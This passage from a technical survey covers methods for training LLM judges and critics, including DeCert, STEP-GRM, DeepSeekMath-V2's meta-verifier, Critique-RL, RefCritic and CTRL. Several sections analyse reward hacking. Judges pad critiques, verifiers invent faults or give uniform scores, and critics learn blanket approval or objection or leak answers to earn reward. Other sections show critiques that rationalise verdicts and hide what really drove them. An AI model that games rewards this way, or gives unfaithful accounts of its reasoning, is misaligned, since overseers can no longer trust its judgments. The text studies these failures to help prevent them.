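Keypoint-F1 is open to the same padding, since it doesn't penalize claims outside the rubric. Li and colleagues found no sign of it, and EnGRICH's critiques were about as long as those of the other judges. But they trained for only one pass through the data, and RM-NLHF's judge started repeating itself only late in a much longer training run. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither a fixed checker nor the ranking of rubrics rules out reward hacking.

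## Checking critiques without a human-written reference

Human critiques are scarce, and even careful annotators leave out valid reasons. Three projects instead have models check critiques' claims against the answers they evaluate. DeCert scores finished critiques and builds training pairs from the scores. STEP-GRM checks the judge's comparison on each criterion during reinforcement learning. DeepSeekMath-V2, which judges mathematical proofs, checks whether the faults the judge reports are real.

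### How DeCert scores a critique

Sun and colleagues introduced DeCert in *Judging the Justification* (October 2026). Their judge writes its critique in a fixed form. For each criterion, such as correctness or clarity, it makes a checkable claim about each answer, names a winner or a tie, and explains why. The criteria have preset weights, which for code and science questions are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for instruction following, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity.

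Soundness measures whether the critique's claims are true and its conclusions follow from them. A checking model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, and a conclusion can't score higher than the weakest claim it rests on. If s is the lowest score among the claims under one criterion and w is that criterion's weight, then

soundness = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … over all criteria

If a claim about correctness scores 0.5 and everything else scores 1, soundness is 0.5^0.40, or 0.76. The same score for a claim about clarity would leave soundness at 0.90.

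Coverage measures whether the critique mentions the important differences between the two answers. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and both answers, without seeing any critique or verdict, and lists up to six important issues, each with an importance from 1 to 3. Another check finds the claim in the critique that best addresses each issue and rates the match 0, 0.5 or 1. Each claim can count toward only one issue.

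coverage = sum of (importance × match × claim's soundness) / sum of importance

If the list contains a fatal calculation error with importance 3 and a formatting problem with importance 1, a critique that mentions only the formatting problem scores 1/4.

Decision support measures whether the verdict follows from the comparisons that the critique has established. It makes the least favorable assumption about anything the critique leaves open. In the simplest case, where the critique awards each criterion to one answer, calls it a tie or doesn't settle it, the formula is

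decision support = (1 + F − U) / 2

F is the total weight of the criteria that favor the chosen answer. U is the total weight of those that favor the other answer or remain unsettled, and a tie adds to neither. If a critique of two science answers establishes that A wins on correctness and instruction following but doesn't mention the other two criteria, F is 0.65, U is 0.35 and the score is 0.65. If the critique also said those two criteria were ties, the score would rise to 0.83.

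Under this formula, a critique gets full decision support only if it favors the winner on every criterion. If it says the losing answer is clearer, its score drops to 0.85. Soundness is supposed to catch criteria awarded to the wrong answer, but an accurate concession still lowers the decision-support score.

The overall quality of a critique, Q, is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so high scores on two can't offset a very low score on the third.

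### Pairs of critiques with the same correct verdict

For each training pair, Sun and colleagues sampled three critiques from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They ranked the eight by a total score that combines the verdict with the quality of the critique. With O equal to 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and a weight of 0.5 on quality,

total = (O + 0.5 × Q) / 1.5

A correct verdict with the worst possible critique scores 1/1.5, or 0.67, while a wrong verdict with a perfect critique scores 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A correct verdict therefore always outranks a wrong one, and critique quality only affects the ranking among critiques whose verdicts are equally right or wrong.

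When the eight critiques include both correct and wrong verdicts, the highest- and lowest-ranked become a DPO pair. When all eight verdicts are correct, verdict labels alone provide no contrast for training, but DeCert pairs the best critique with the worst if their quality differs by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 DPO pairs come from these all-correct examples. DeCert discards examples on which every verdict is wrong.

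One of these pairs concerns how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gives about 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Both critiques choose A, but only one identifies the conversion error. The other calls B's answer of five minutes factually correct and prefers A mostly for its presentation.

| Score | Critique that finds the error | Critique that accepts five minutes |
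|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.944 | 0.232 |
| Coverage | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Decision support | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Overall quality | 0.981 | 0.488 |

The second critique's perfect score for decision support is odd, since only verified comparisons are supposed to count. The check evidently passed its comparisons even though they relied on a false claim, and the problem showed up only in the other two scores.

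### DeCert against verdict-only training

Sun and colleagues also trained judges on data from the same source that they selected only by verdict. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench and, for JudgeBench, the share of pairs that the judge got right in both presentation orders.

| Judge | RM-Bench | JudgeBench, both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, verdict only | 63.3% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeCert | 67.0% | 42.6% |
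| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 73.5% | 48.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, DeCert | 76.2% | 52.0% |

The gains are similar for both models, from 2.7 to 3.7 points. Some of them may come from more data, because the verdict-only judges couldn't use the 3,000 pairs in which both verdicts were correct.

The paper emphasizes larger improvements in consistency between answer orders. On HelpSteer3, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose by 14.8 points for Llama and 9.3 for Qwen, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same after a swap rose by 13.0 and 13.5 points. However, these figures compare DeCert with untrained models, and training on verdicts alone can also reduce order bias, as it did for J1.

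RM-Bench is a better test. There, adding the pairs with two correct verdicts raised the Llama judge's accuracy in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. This 6.2-point gain is larger than the 3.7-point gain in ordinary accuracy, so the judge probably became more consistent as well as more accurate. DeCert never trained on swapped pairs. A plausible explanation is that a verdict based on a specific error, such as the wrong conversion, is less likely to change when the answers are swapped.

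Adding the same-verdict pairs also brought the critiques closer to human ones, although DeCert doesn't train on human critiques. Average precision against the HelpSteer3 checklists rose from 0.221 to 0.262.

The results depend heavily on how the three scores are combined. Building the training pairs with an ordinary average instead of the cube root of the product gave an accuracy in both orders of only 43.0% on RM-Bench, lower than with verdict-only training. An ordinary average gives 0.67 to a sound and thorough critique that contradicts its own verdict, while the product gives it zero.

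### Judging one criterion at a time

DeCert scores critiques before training, while STEP-GRM (Chen et al., *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, November 2026) supervises them during training. The STEP-GRM judge lists criteria, marks each as favoring A, favoring B or neutral, and then gives a verdict.

A separate 4-billion-parameter model, called the probe, checks these marks. For each criterion, the probe receives only the question, both answers and that criterion, and labels one answer as better or the two as tied. It doesn't receive the judge's verdict, marks or other criteria, so it can't copy the judge's overall preference. Chen and colleagues trained the probe on 10,000 single-criterion examples from a 397-billion-parameter teacher, then froze it.

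The judge's reward is 1 for a correct verdict, plus the share of its marks that agree with the probe, plus 0.2 for correct formatting. Suppose the label is A and the judge marks A as the winner on all five of its criteria, but the probe picks B on two. Leaving formatting aside, the reward is 1.6. The reward would have been 2 if the judge had marked B on those two criteria and still chosen A. One-sided critiques, which DeCert's decision support slightly favors, therefore get a lower reward here unless the probe also picks the winner on every criterion.

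Another part of the training helps the judge choose its criteria. After the judge writes an evaluation, the same model processes it again with a reference rubric in the prompt, and training gives more weight to the tokens that the rubric makes more probable. STEP-GRM therefore uses references, though they apparently come from the teacher rather than human annotators. Neither the rubric nor the probe is needed after training.

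Chen and colleagues tested the result on HelpSteer3, using human feedback only for evaluation. Local accuracy is the share of marks that are correct, counting only criteria that match a point in the human feedback. Each of the last two rows shows STEP-GRM with one part removed.

| Training | Verdict accuracy | Match with human criteria | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher evaluations | 72.75% | 30.18% | 58.62% |
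| Then reinforcement learning on verdicts only | 74.93% | 27.43% | 54.28% |
| Then full STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 35.25% | 65.75% |
| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15% | 28.76% | 63.37% |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56% | 32.47% | 56.45% |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's verdicts more accurate but its individual comparisons worse. The Qwen team found the same kind of decline in its verdict-only judges, using a different measure. The probe accounts for most of the gain in local accuracy, and rubric guidance accounts for most of the gain in the choice of criteria.

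### Better comparisons, slightly better verdicts

STEP-GRM raised local accuracy by 11.5 points compared with verdict-only training, but raised verdict accuracy by only 1.8 points. The gain on outside benchmarks was also small. The 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench rose from 78.3% to 79.7%.

One reason for the gap is that many wrong comparisons don't change the verdict. In the example with five criteria, the judge chose A whether or not it conceded two of them to B. Correcting a comparison changes the verdict only when the error had decided it. A benchmark that scores only verdicts doesn't measure the other corrections, which still matter to anyone who reads the critique or uses it to revise an answer.

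Most of the probe's value comes from its training. With an untrained Qwen3-4B as the probe, the average was 78.5%, about the same as with no probe (78.6%), and an untrained model with 32 billion parameters reached only 78.9%. Doubling the size of the trained probe made no difference. The probe seems to help mainly by passing on the teacher's judgment of individual criteria, so it also passes on any mistakes the teacher makes consistently.

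### Invented faults in mathematical proofs

A judge has to read the argument of a proof because there is no final number to compare with an answer key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained such a judge, called a verifier. It lists the faults it finds in a proof and gives a score of 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians provided the labels by scoring a set of proofs on the same scale.

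The verifier's initial reward, apart from a formatting check, was

score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This reward doesn't depend on the faults listed. If a proof fails because it omits a case, the verifier can score it 0, object to a valid step, and still earn full reward. Matching the expert's score is also much easier than locating the error, because there are only three scores to choose from. A verifier that gave every proof 0.5 would always earn at least half the reward.

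To close this gap, the mathematicians also rated a sample of the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether each reported fault exists and whether the faults justify the score. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are wrong. Otherwise, it gets 0.5 if some faults are wrong, its score doesn't fit the faults, or its wording is inaccurate, and 1 if it has none of these problems. The new reward is this rating multiplied by the score reward. The table shows the reward for a proof that the experts scored 0, assuming the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

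| Verifier's analysis | Score reward | Meta-verifier's rating | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults only, score 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Real and invented faults, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Invented faults only, score 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No faults, score 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No faults, score 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As the last row shows, the meta-verifier is designed to check only the faults that an analysis reports. It is instructed to accept an analysis that reports none, even if the proof contains obvious errors. Only the score reward penalizes the verifier for missing those errors. Even together, the two rewards don't require the verifier to list every flaw, because it can earn full reward on a proof with three fatal flaws by correctly reporting just one.

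With the new reward, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier supplied both the reward during training and the ratings in this test, so part of the rise could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. New expert ratings would have shown how much the analyses had improved.

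### Who checks the checker

All three methods rely on another model to check the judge, and that model can also be wrong, though its task is hopefully easier. Shao and colleagues argue that confirming a reported fault takes less skill than finding one, and they used this idea to phase out human labels. For each new proof, the verifier writes many analyses, and the meta-verifier votes several times on each one that reports a fault. The proof gets the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses support, or a score of 1 if the votes confirm no faults. Proofs that fit neither case are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset.

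In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that quality checks showed good agreement with experts but give no figures. The proofs the system later wrote provide some outside evidence. Mathematicians gave its solutions to the 2024 Putnam competition 118 of 120 points, and the solutions they accepted as complete had all passed 64 separate verifications. This is a strong result for the whole system, but it doesn't isolate the meta-verifier's contribution.

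Sun and colleagues tested their checker by planting flaws in 2,000 critiques and counting how often the overall quality score fell by more than 0.05. It fell by that much in 89.5% of critiques with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but in only 67.4% of those with important reasons deleted. The three scores detect different problems. For example, the soundness score detected only 1% of the reversed verdicts, while the decision support score detected 95.5%. The checker also penalized some harmless changes, lowering the score in 16.5% of critiques when the researchers added a genuine strength of the losing answer and in 20.5% when they added true but irrelevant details.

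Missing reasons are hard to detect partly because the list of important issues is unreliable. On 500 human-annotated examples, GPT-4o-mini's lists contained only 29% of the issues people had identified, and the larger GPT-4o did no better. People also disagree about which faults matter, so a perfect match isn't realistic. DeCert's coverage score measures agreement with GPT-4o-mini's list, so it still relies on a reference, though a cheaper one than a human-written list. The soundness and decision support scores don't use a reference.

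A checker also has to stay reliable when a judge is trained to score well on it. *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?* (2026) points out that when a score averages over claims and the model being scored chooses how many to make, the model can raise its score by leaving out the risky ones. STEP-GRM's criterion reward is an average of this kind, so a judge could raise its reward by listing only one or two criteria on which the comparison is obvious. Rubric guidance works against this, but it has a small weight in training. DeCert is less exposed because it scores a fixed set of critiques in advance, so the judge cannot adapt to the checker.

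Freezing the checker, as STEP-GRM does, keeps it from drifting along with the judge. But a frozen checker may become less accurate as the judge's critiques change, as RM-NLHF's frozen MetaRM did. STEP-GRM's probe may lose less accuracy because it takes only a criterion and the two answers as input, not the judge's reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained for 500 steps, which may be too few to show whether it does.

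### Whether the critique causes the verdict

A judge may still reach its verdict for other reasons and then write a sound critique to support it, and none of the three methods rules this out.

Agreement between a critique and a verdict is poor evidence that the critique influenced the verdict. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had untrained judges score answers to medical and scientific questions, writing the critique either before or after the verdict. A critique written afterwards can't have affected the verdict. Yet in seven of eight settings, those critiques supported their verdicts more often than critiques written first, since the judge only had to justify a conclusion it had already reached.

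Critiques can also omit things that affected the verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) inserted irrelevant labels into the prompts of six judge models, for example saying that an answer came from an expert, an ordinary person or a language model. These labels strongly shifted the verdicts, and the judges most favored answers attributed to experts, but the critiques hardly ever mentioned the labels. Checking each stated reason, as DeCert does, wouldn't reveal an influence that the critique leaves out.

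A more direct approach is to change something, most simply by removing the critique, and see how the verdicts change. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this and found that weaker judges became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly. Writing out reasons evidently contributes to some judges' verdicts, but others can do the same reasoning without writing it down.

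Sun and colleagues instead edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs so that an important issue no longer applied, or applied differently, and checked whether the critique changed to match. After DeCert training, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and in 11.1% it repeated a claim that was no longer true, down from 34.0%. This shows that the critiques respond to the answers' content, but it can't show that the verdicts respond to the critiques, because both could depend on the answers separately.

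Testing that link requires changing the critique while keeping everything else the same. Devasier (2026) did this in *Reasoning or Rationalization?* with LLaDA-8B, which had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted each of 500 claims and justify its verdict. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in all parts of its output over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Devasier could therefore fix either the verdict or the justification and have the model generate the other.

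When given a wrong verdict, the model justified it in 56% of cases, usually with faulty logic or invented facts. In the other 44%, its justification contradicted the verdict. Devasier then gave the model these corrupted justifications, hid words that revealed the verdict, such as "true" and "supported", and had the model fill in the verdict. Its accuracy was 57.3%, compared with 97.1% when it received justifications written by people and between 86% and 89% when it wrote both the justification and the verdict itself.

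The written reasons can thus change the verdict substantially. But when LLaDA could fill in its output in any order, it usually settled on a verdict within the first few steps, before the justification was finished, even if the prompt asked for the justification first. Delaying the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place lowered accuracy from 86.2% to 71.9%, because mistakes in the justification overturned correct verdicts. Zhang and colleagues found that writing the verdict first gave the highest accuracy in five of eight settings, and they similarly suggest that an inaccurate critique may lead a weak judge to the wrong verdict.

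These numbers may not carry over to most judges, because LLaDA checks facts rather than comparing answers, and most judges write from left to right, which LLaDA does not. In *Judging in Latent Space*, Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment on a judge that compares pairs of answers and reasons in vectors rather than words. They changed one criterion in its rubric to favor a particular answer, recorded the resulting reasoning, and inserted it into a run with the original rubric. Over 398 pairs, this shifted the judge's preference toward the favored answer. The reasoning therefore influenced the verdict, but it was not a critique that anyone could read. An equivalent test on a judge with written critiques would replace its critique with one that makes a different point about the same two answers.

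A developer could also reward the judge when its verdict depends on its critique, but experience with reasoning models suggests caution. A common way to measure dependence is to remove part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. According to *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded on this measure learned to write shorter, less informative reasoning. They then guessed more, so removing any part of the reasoning easily changed their answers, and the measured dependence rose.

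## Rewarding critiques for the corrections they produce

A developer can test a critique by having a second model revise its answer after reading the critique, then rewarding the critique if the revision is better. This replaces comparing the critique with a reference or having another model check it. When the answer is a mathematics solution or a program, the developer can check for improvement with an answer key or a set of tests, so nobody has to write or grade a critique.

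This reward can distinguish between critiques that reach the same verdict, which verdict labels can't do. In DeCert's example about the travel time of light, both critiques reached the right verdict, but only the one that found the conversion error would help a model fix answer B.

Papers on this method call the judge a critic. It usually assesses one answer instead of comparing two, so its verdict is "right" or "wrong". Its critique includes suggestions, which a second model, the reviser, acts on. The reviser is usually the model that wrote the answer, and its parameters normally stay fixed while the critic learns.

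### Revision rewards on their own

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-RL*, first tried rewarding a critic only for revisions. They used a 3-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested three rewards:

- The first is 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- The second is the change in correctness, which is 1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise.
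- The third is 1 for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a right answer that stays right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards made the critic too cautious. Its critiques turned fewer right answers into wrong ones but became little better at correcting wrong answers. These two rewards had similar effects because the second subtracts the same number from the reward for every critique of a given answer, which leaves the critiques' ranking unchanged. The third reward made the critic too aggressive, so it corrected more wrong answers but kept turning right answers into wrong ones. With all three rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognizing the other.

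A calculation suggests why. Suppose a critic can't tell whether certain answers are right, and 70% of them are. The reviser keeps every answer the critic approves. When the critic objects, the reviser makes 30% of the right answers wrong and corrects 30% of the wrong ones. Under the first reward, the critic averages 0.70 by approving everything and 0.58 by objecting to everything, so it learns to approve. Under the third, it averages 0.14 by approving and 0.19 by objecting, so it learns to object. In both cases, the critic increases its reward without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

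Perfect verdicts on whether answers are right or wrong would raise the reward for corrections only from 0.70 to 0.79, because the reviser would still fail to repair most of the wrong answers. A reward for the verdict itself would rise from 0.70 to 1.

### Critique-RL's two stages

Xi and colleagues therefore train the verdict first. They start by fine-tuning the critic on critiques from a model of similar size, keeping those that led to correct revisions. Stage I is ordinary verdict-only reinforcement learning, applied to verdicts on single answers. In Stage II, the reward is

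R + β × V

R is 1 if the revised answer is right, and V is 1 if the verdict on the original answer is right. The paper gives β as 0.2 in its main text and 0.9 in an appendix. A penalty also keeps the critic close to its Stage I version. Each stage lasts 500 steps.

The table shows results on three sets of mathematics problems, with 3-billion-parameter models as both critic and reviser. "Solved" is the share of problems answered correctly after revision, and "verdicts" is the share of original answers that the critic judged correctly. Retroformer and CTRL are earlier methods that reward only revisions in their reinforcement learning stage. Xi and colleagues retrained both for this comparison.

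| Critic | MATH solved | MATH verdicts | GSM8K solved | GSM8K verdicts | AQuA solved | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | – | 66.0% | – | 50.0% | – |
| Fine-tuned only | 44.2% | 66.5% | 69.1% | 76.3% | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Retroformer | 44.5% | 65.1% | 70.5% | 77.6% | 51.2% | 58.4% |
| CTRL | 46.1% | 69.3% | 70.6% | 76.7% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% | 75.9% | 87.4% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

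Retroformer and CTRL hardly improved on the fine-tuned critic's verdicts, and Retroformer made them worse on two of the three sets. Critique-RL improved both the verdicts and the share of problems solved in every case. With 7-billion-parameter models, it solved 58.4% of MATH problems and judged 85.2% of answers correctly, compared with 53.9% and 71.4% for CTRL.

### What each stage contributed

Xi and colleagues also removed parts of the method, again with the smaller models.

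| Training | MATH solved | MATH verdicts | AQuA solved | AQuA verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| Stage I only | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Stage II only | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Both stages, but Stage II without the verdict reward and penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |

Stage I raised verdict accuracy on MATH by 12 points but raised the share of problems solved by only 1.7 points. Stage II then raised that share by another 2.7 points. In one example from the paper, the Stage I critic notices that an answer is wrong but gives poor advice, and the revision is wrong too. The Stage II critic's advice leads to the right answer.

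In the last row, a critic whose verdicts were already well trained was then trained on revisions alone. Its verdict accuracy on AQuA fell from 68.2% to 61.6%, slightly below its level before Stage I. Each reward depends only loosely on the half of the output it doesn't target, so verdict labels can leave critiques unsound and revision rewards can leave verdicts inaccurate.

The order of the stages seems to matter less than having a verdict reward throughout. Stage II alone, which includes a verdict reward, came within a point of the full method on MATH. The gap on AQuA was 2.8 points, but that is only seven of the test's 254 questions.

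Critique-RL improved the critic's suggestions as well as its verdicts. When the researchers told each critic whether the original answer was right, so that only its suggestions could make a difference, Critique-RL still solved 53.3% of MATH problems, compared with 50.2% for CTRL.

### A second test in mathematics

*RefCritic* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) independently reached a similar design. Fine-tuning a 14-billion-parameter critic on critiques with correct verdicts raised its verdict accuracy on answers to the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 51.8% to 80.6%. But its critiques raised the share of problems solved only from 14.4% to 15.0%. Many located an error without explaining how to fix it, or merely restated the problem.

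Their reinforcement learning also starts with the verdict reward and later adds a revision reward, which is the share of eight revisions that reach the right answer. The revision reward counts only when the critic has correctly identified a wrong answer, so a critic that approves a mistake gets no credit if a revision happens to fix it. The table shows the share of problems solved after revision.

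| Training of the critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, longer training | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
| Verdict reward, then both | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The fairest baseline for the last row is longer training on verdicts alone, and the revision reward added 1.3 to 2.1 points over it. The verdict reward contributed more, so in mathematics, learning to judge answers correctly evidently teaches a critic a good deal about correcting them. With a stronger starting model, adding the revision reward raised the AIME 2025 score by 1.2 points but slightly lowered the other two.

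### CTRL and programs that must pass tests

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* introduced CTRL, which trains a model to critique code. The critic and the reviser both start from the same 32-billion-parameter coding model. The researchers first run programs on their tests and give the critic the outcome as a hint, such as the failing input, the expected output and the actual output. The critic writes critiques using these hints, and the researchers then fine-tune it to write the same critiques without them. During reinforcement learning, a critique earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

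On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, 7.9% of the original programs passed. Revising them with the fine-tuned critic's advice raised the pass rate to 8.4%, no higher than with an untrained critic. The advice repaired 3.5% of all programs but broke 3.0%, more than a third of those that had worked. After reinforcement learning, the critic's advice repaired 4.7% and broke 0.9%, raising the pass rate to 11.8%. This matched the result from an untrained critic that could see the test results, which the trained critic could not. Five rounds of critique and revision raised the pass rate to 16.2%.

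The verdicts followed the pattern that Xi and colleagues later described. The verdicts' F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 during fine-tuning, when the hints supplied the correct verdict. Reinforcement learning on revisions then raised it only to 69.1. The critic became better at recognizing failing programs and slightly worse at recognizing working ones.

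The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it had trained with. GPT-4o's pass rate on CodeContests rose from 20.6% to 23.0% with the critic's advice, and to 21.0% when GPT-4o critiqued itself. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with advice from the untrained critic (35.4%) than from the trained one (33.4%). The trained critic had seen only code in training, but JudgeBench required it to choose between GPT-4o's answers on many subjects. It scored 64.3%, about level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

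Revision rewards are noisy because they depend on two random samples, the critique and the revision. A good critique can receive no reward because the reviser makes a mistake. The researchers first tried PPO, which trains an extra network to predict rewards, but its predictions were unstable, so they switched to GRPO, which needs no such network.

### Rewarding a critic for convincing a judge

Training can also reward a critic when its critique leads another model to the correct verdict. An appendix to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with an ordinary verdict reward. The critic reads mathematics solutions from a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash model. In one version, it receives a reward when its own assessment is correct. In the other, a frozen and weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique,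 and the critic receives a reward when the judge reaches the correct verdict.

The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well under the first reward, including solutions to new problems, but improved only slowly under the second. Since the first experiment showed that the model could learn to recognize wrong solutions, the difficulty must lie in getting the judge to act on the critique. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge may be too noisy to give a clear signal, or may too rarely change its initial judgment. They plot both rewards but caution that the two aren't directly comparable.

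Suppose the weaker judge is right 70% of the time after a useless critique and 75% after an excellent one. The excellent critique earns only 0.05 more on average, so it takes many samples to detect the difference. A critic rewarded for its own verdict gains or loses the full point each time. Revision rewards have the same weakness when the reviser largely ignores the critique.

### Weak critics and stronger revisers

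CTRL's success with GPT-4o raises the question of how weak a critic can be and still help. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had small untrained models critique larger models' answers, which the larger models then revised. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Test | Critic and reviser | One attempt, without and with critique | Sixteen attempts, without and with critique |
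|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 | 50.5%, 52.0% | 83.8%, 90.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-mini, Phi-4 | 61.6%, 72.1% | 77.8%, 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 71.7%, 75.0% | 86.7%, 90.0% |

Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of the AIME problems itself, yet a model that solved 72% gave better answers after receiving Qwen3-1.7B's critiques. The gain on one attempt amounts to two problems out of 60.

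According to Jin and colleagues, a useful critique points the reviser in a direction that isn't misleading. It can point out a missing condition or a boundary case to check without identifying the exact error or the correct answer. The reviser, which is the stronger model, can then use knowledge that the critic lacks.

To test how much critique quality matters, they reused one critique per problem for all 16 answers. The solve rate on GPQA Diamond was 92.4% with critiques that had previously corrected a wrong answer, 87.4% with random critiques, and 83.3% with critiques that had previously spoiled a right answer, slightly below the 83.8% without any critique. The 92.4% is somewhat inflated, because the selection used the correct answers and the chosen critique had already worked once on the same problem.

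On IFEval, even the worst critiques led to a score of 88.0%, ten points higher than with no critique. Much of this gain probably came from the chance to revise an answer, since the models without a critique only wrote new ones.

### When the reviser deserves the credit

A capable reviser may find its own mistake while rereading, and the critique then earns a reward for a correction it didn't cause. Xi and colleagues' results probably include such self-corrections. Their fine-tuned critic correctly judged only 24.4% of a strong reasoning model's answers to TheoremQA. The model's original answers were right 21.6% of the time, so approving every answer would have been almost as accurate. After revising its answers, the model still reached 29.8%, close to the 30.4% it reached with Critique-RL, whose verdicts were right twice as often.

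*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the gain from revising an answer depends on the critique. An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 72.3 points on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, and then revised its answers. The average rose by 0.97 points with no critique, 1.01 with a generic critique, 0.55 with a critique of a different answer, and 2.78 with a critique written for the answer being revised. About a third of the 2.78-point gain therefore needed no critique, but specific advice accounted for most of it. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) used a similar control for agents that shop online or carry out simulated science tasks, and found that critic-guided second attempts gained more than simply trying again with the same amount of computation.

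GRPO removes part of this error when every critique in a group concerns the same answer, because a reviser that would have improved the answer anyway raises the average reward for the whole group. Some error due to chance remains, since if one of eight useless critiques happens to precede a successful revision, training reinforces that useless critique.

Kim and colleagues also changed the reward. A large judge model reads the task, the original answer, the critique and the revision, and scores whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed it, and whether that aspect of the answer improved. A critic trained this way gained the 2.78 points above, compared with 2.11 for one rewarded only for better revisions and 1.90 for one rewarded only for critiques that looked good. However, the method again relies on a model to check critiques, and such models make errors.

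Conversely, a sound critique gets no reward if the reviser can't carry it out. In the same study, a judge rated larger critics' critiques higher, but the revisions hardly improved. Larger revisers gained more from the same critiques. A revision reward thus measures how useful a critique is to one reviser, and a critic trained with a weak reviser may learn to give only simple advice.

A critic can also earn the reward without explaining what was wrong, by solving the problem and stating the answer for the reviser to copy. Tang and colleagues screened their fine-tuning data for leaked solutions, and CTRL's prompt forbids giving them, but neither method's revision reward penalizes a leak.

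Despite these loopholes, most of Critique-RL's successful critiques seem to have been good. Xi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the correct solutions and had it grade 600 critiques that had led to a wrong answer being corrected. It rated 93.3% as high quality and found the verdict correct in 96.2%. The sample excludes critiques that failed to fix a wrong answer or made a right one wrong, so it doesn't measure the overall quality of the critic's output.

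### Answers that nobody can check, and the cost of revisions

Most of these experiments use mathematics or code because rewarding a critique requires a reliable way to tell whether the revision is better. For open-ended tasks, a developer has to use another judge. Xi and colleagues used a Skywork scalar reward model to score news summaries before and after revision. The average score rose from 19.7 to 20.8 with the trained critic and to 19.9 with an untrained one. The same reward model supplied the training reward and the test score, so the critic may partly have learned which features that model scores highly. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement (2025)* instead rewards critiques according to preferences between revised answers, and it lists as a limitation that accurate rewards require more data and more preference judgments.

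Rewarding revisions slows training even when answers are easy to check, because each critique requires generating at least one more answer, whereas a verdict only has to be compared with the label. Averaging over several revisions makes the reward less noisy but requires generating even more answers. In RefCritic, eight critiques with eight revisions each require 64 extra solutions for each original answer, or about 8,200 for a training step with 128 answers. Tang and colleagues therefore generated no revisions for the first 600 of their 900 steps.

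## What the judge's training does to the models it scores

A judge can pick the better answer in nearly every benchmark pair and still be a bad source of rewards. A benchmark samples answers that existing models wrote, whereas training moves the policy towards any answer the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates. Suppose a judge is accurate except that it gives the top score to every answer with an odd feature found in one of every 500 answers. Such answers appear in only about 0.4% of pairs, so the flaw hardly changes the judge's benchmark accuracy. But in a training step with 1,000 prompts and eight rollouts for each, about 16 rollouts have the feature. All 16 get the top score, so later steps produce more of them, and eventually most of the policy's answers may have the feature.

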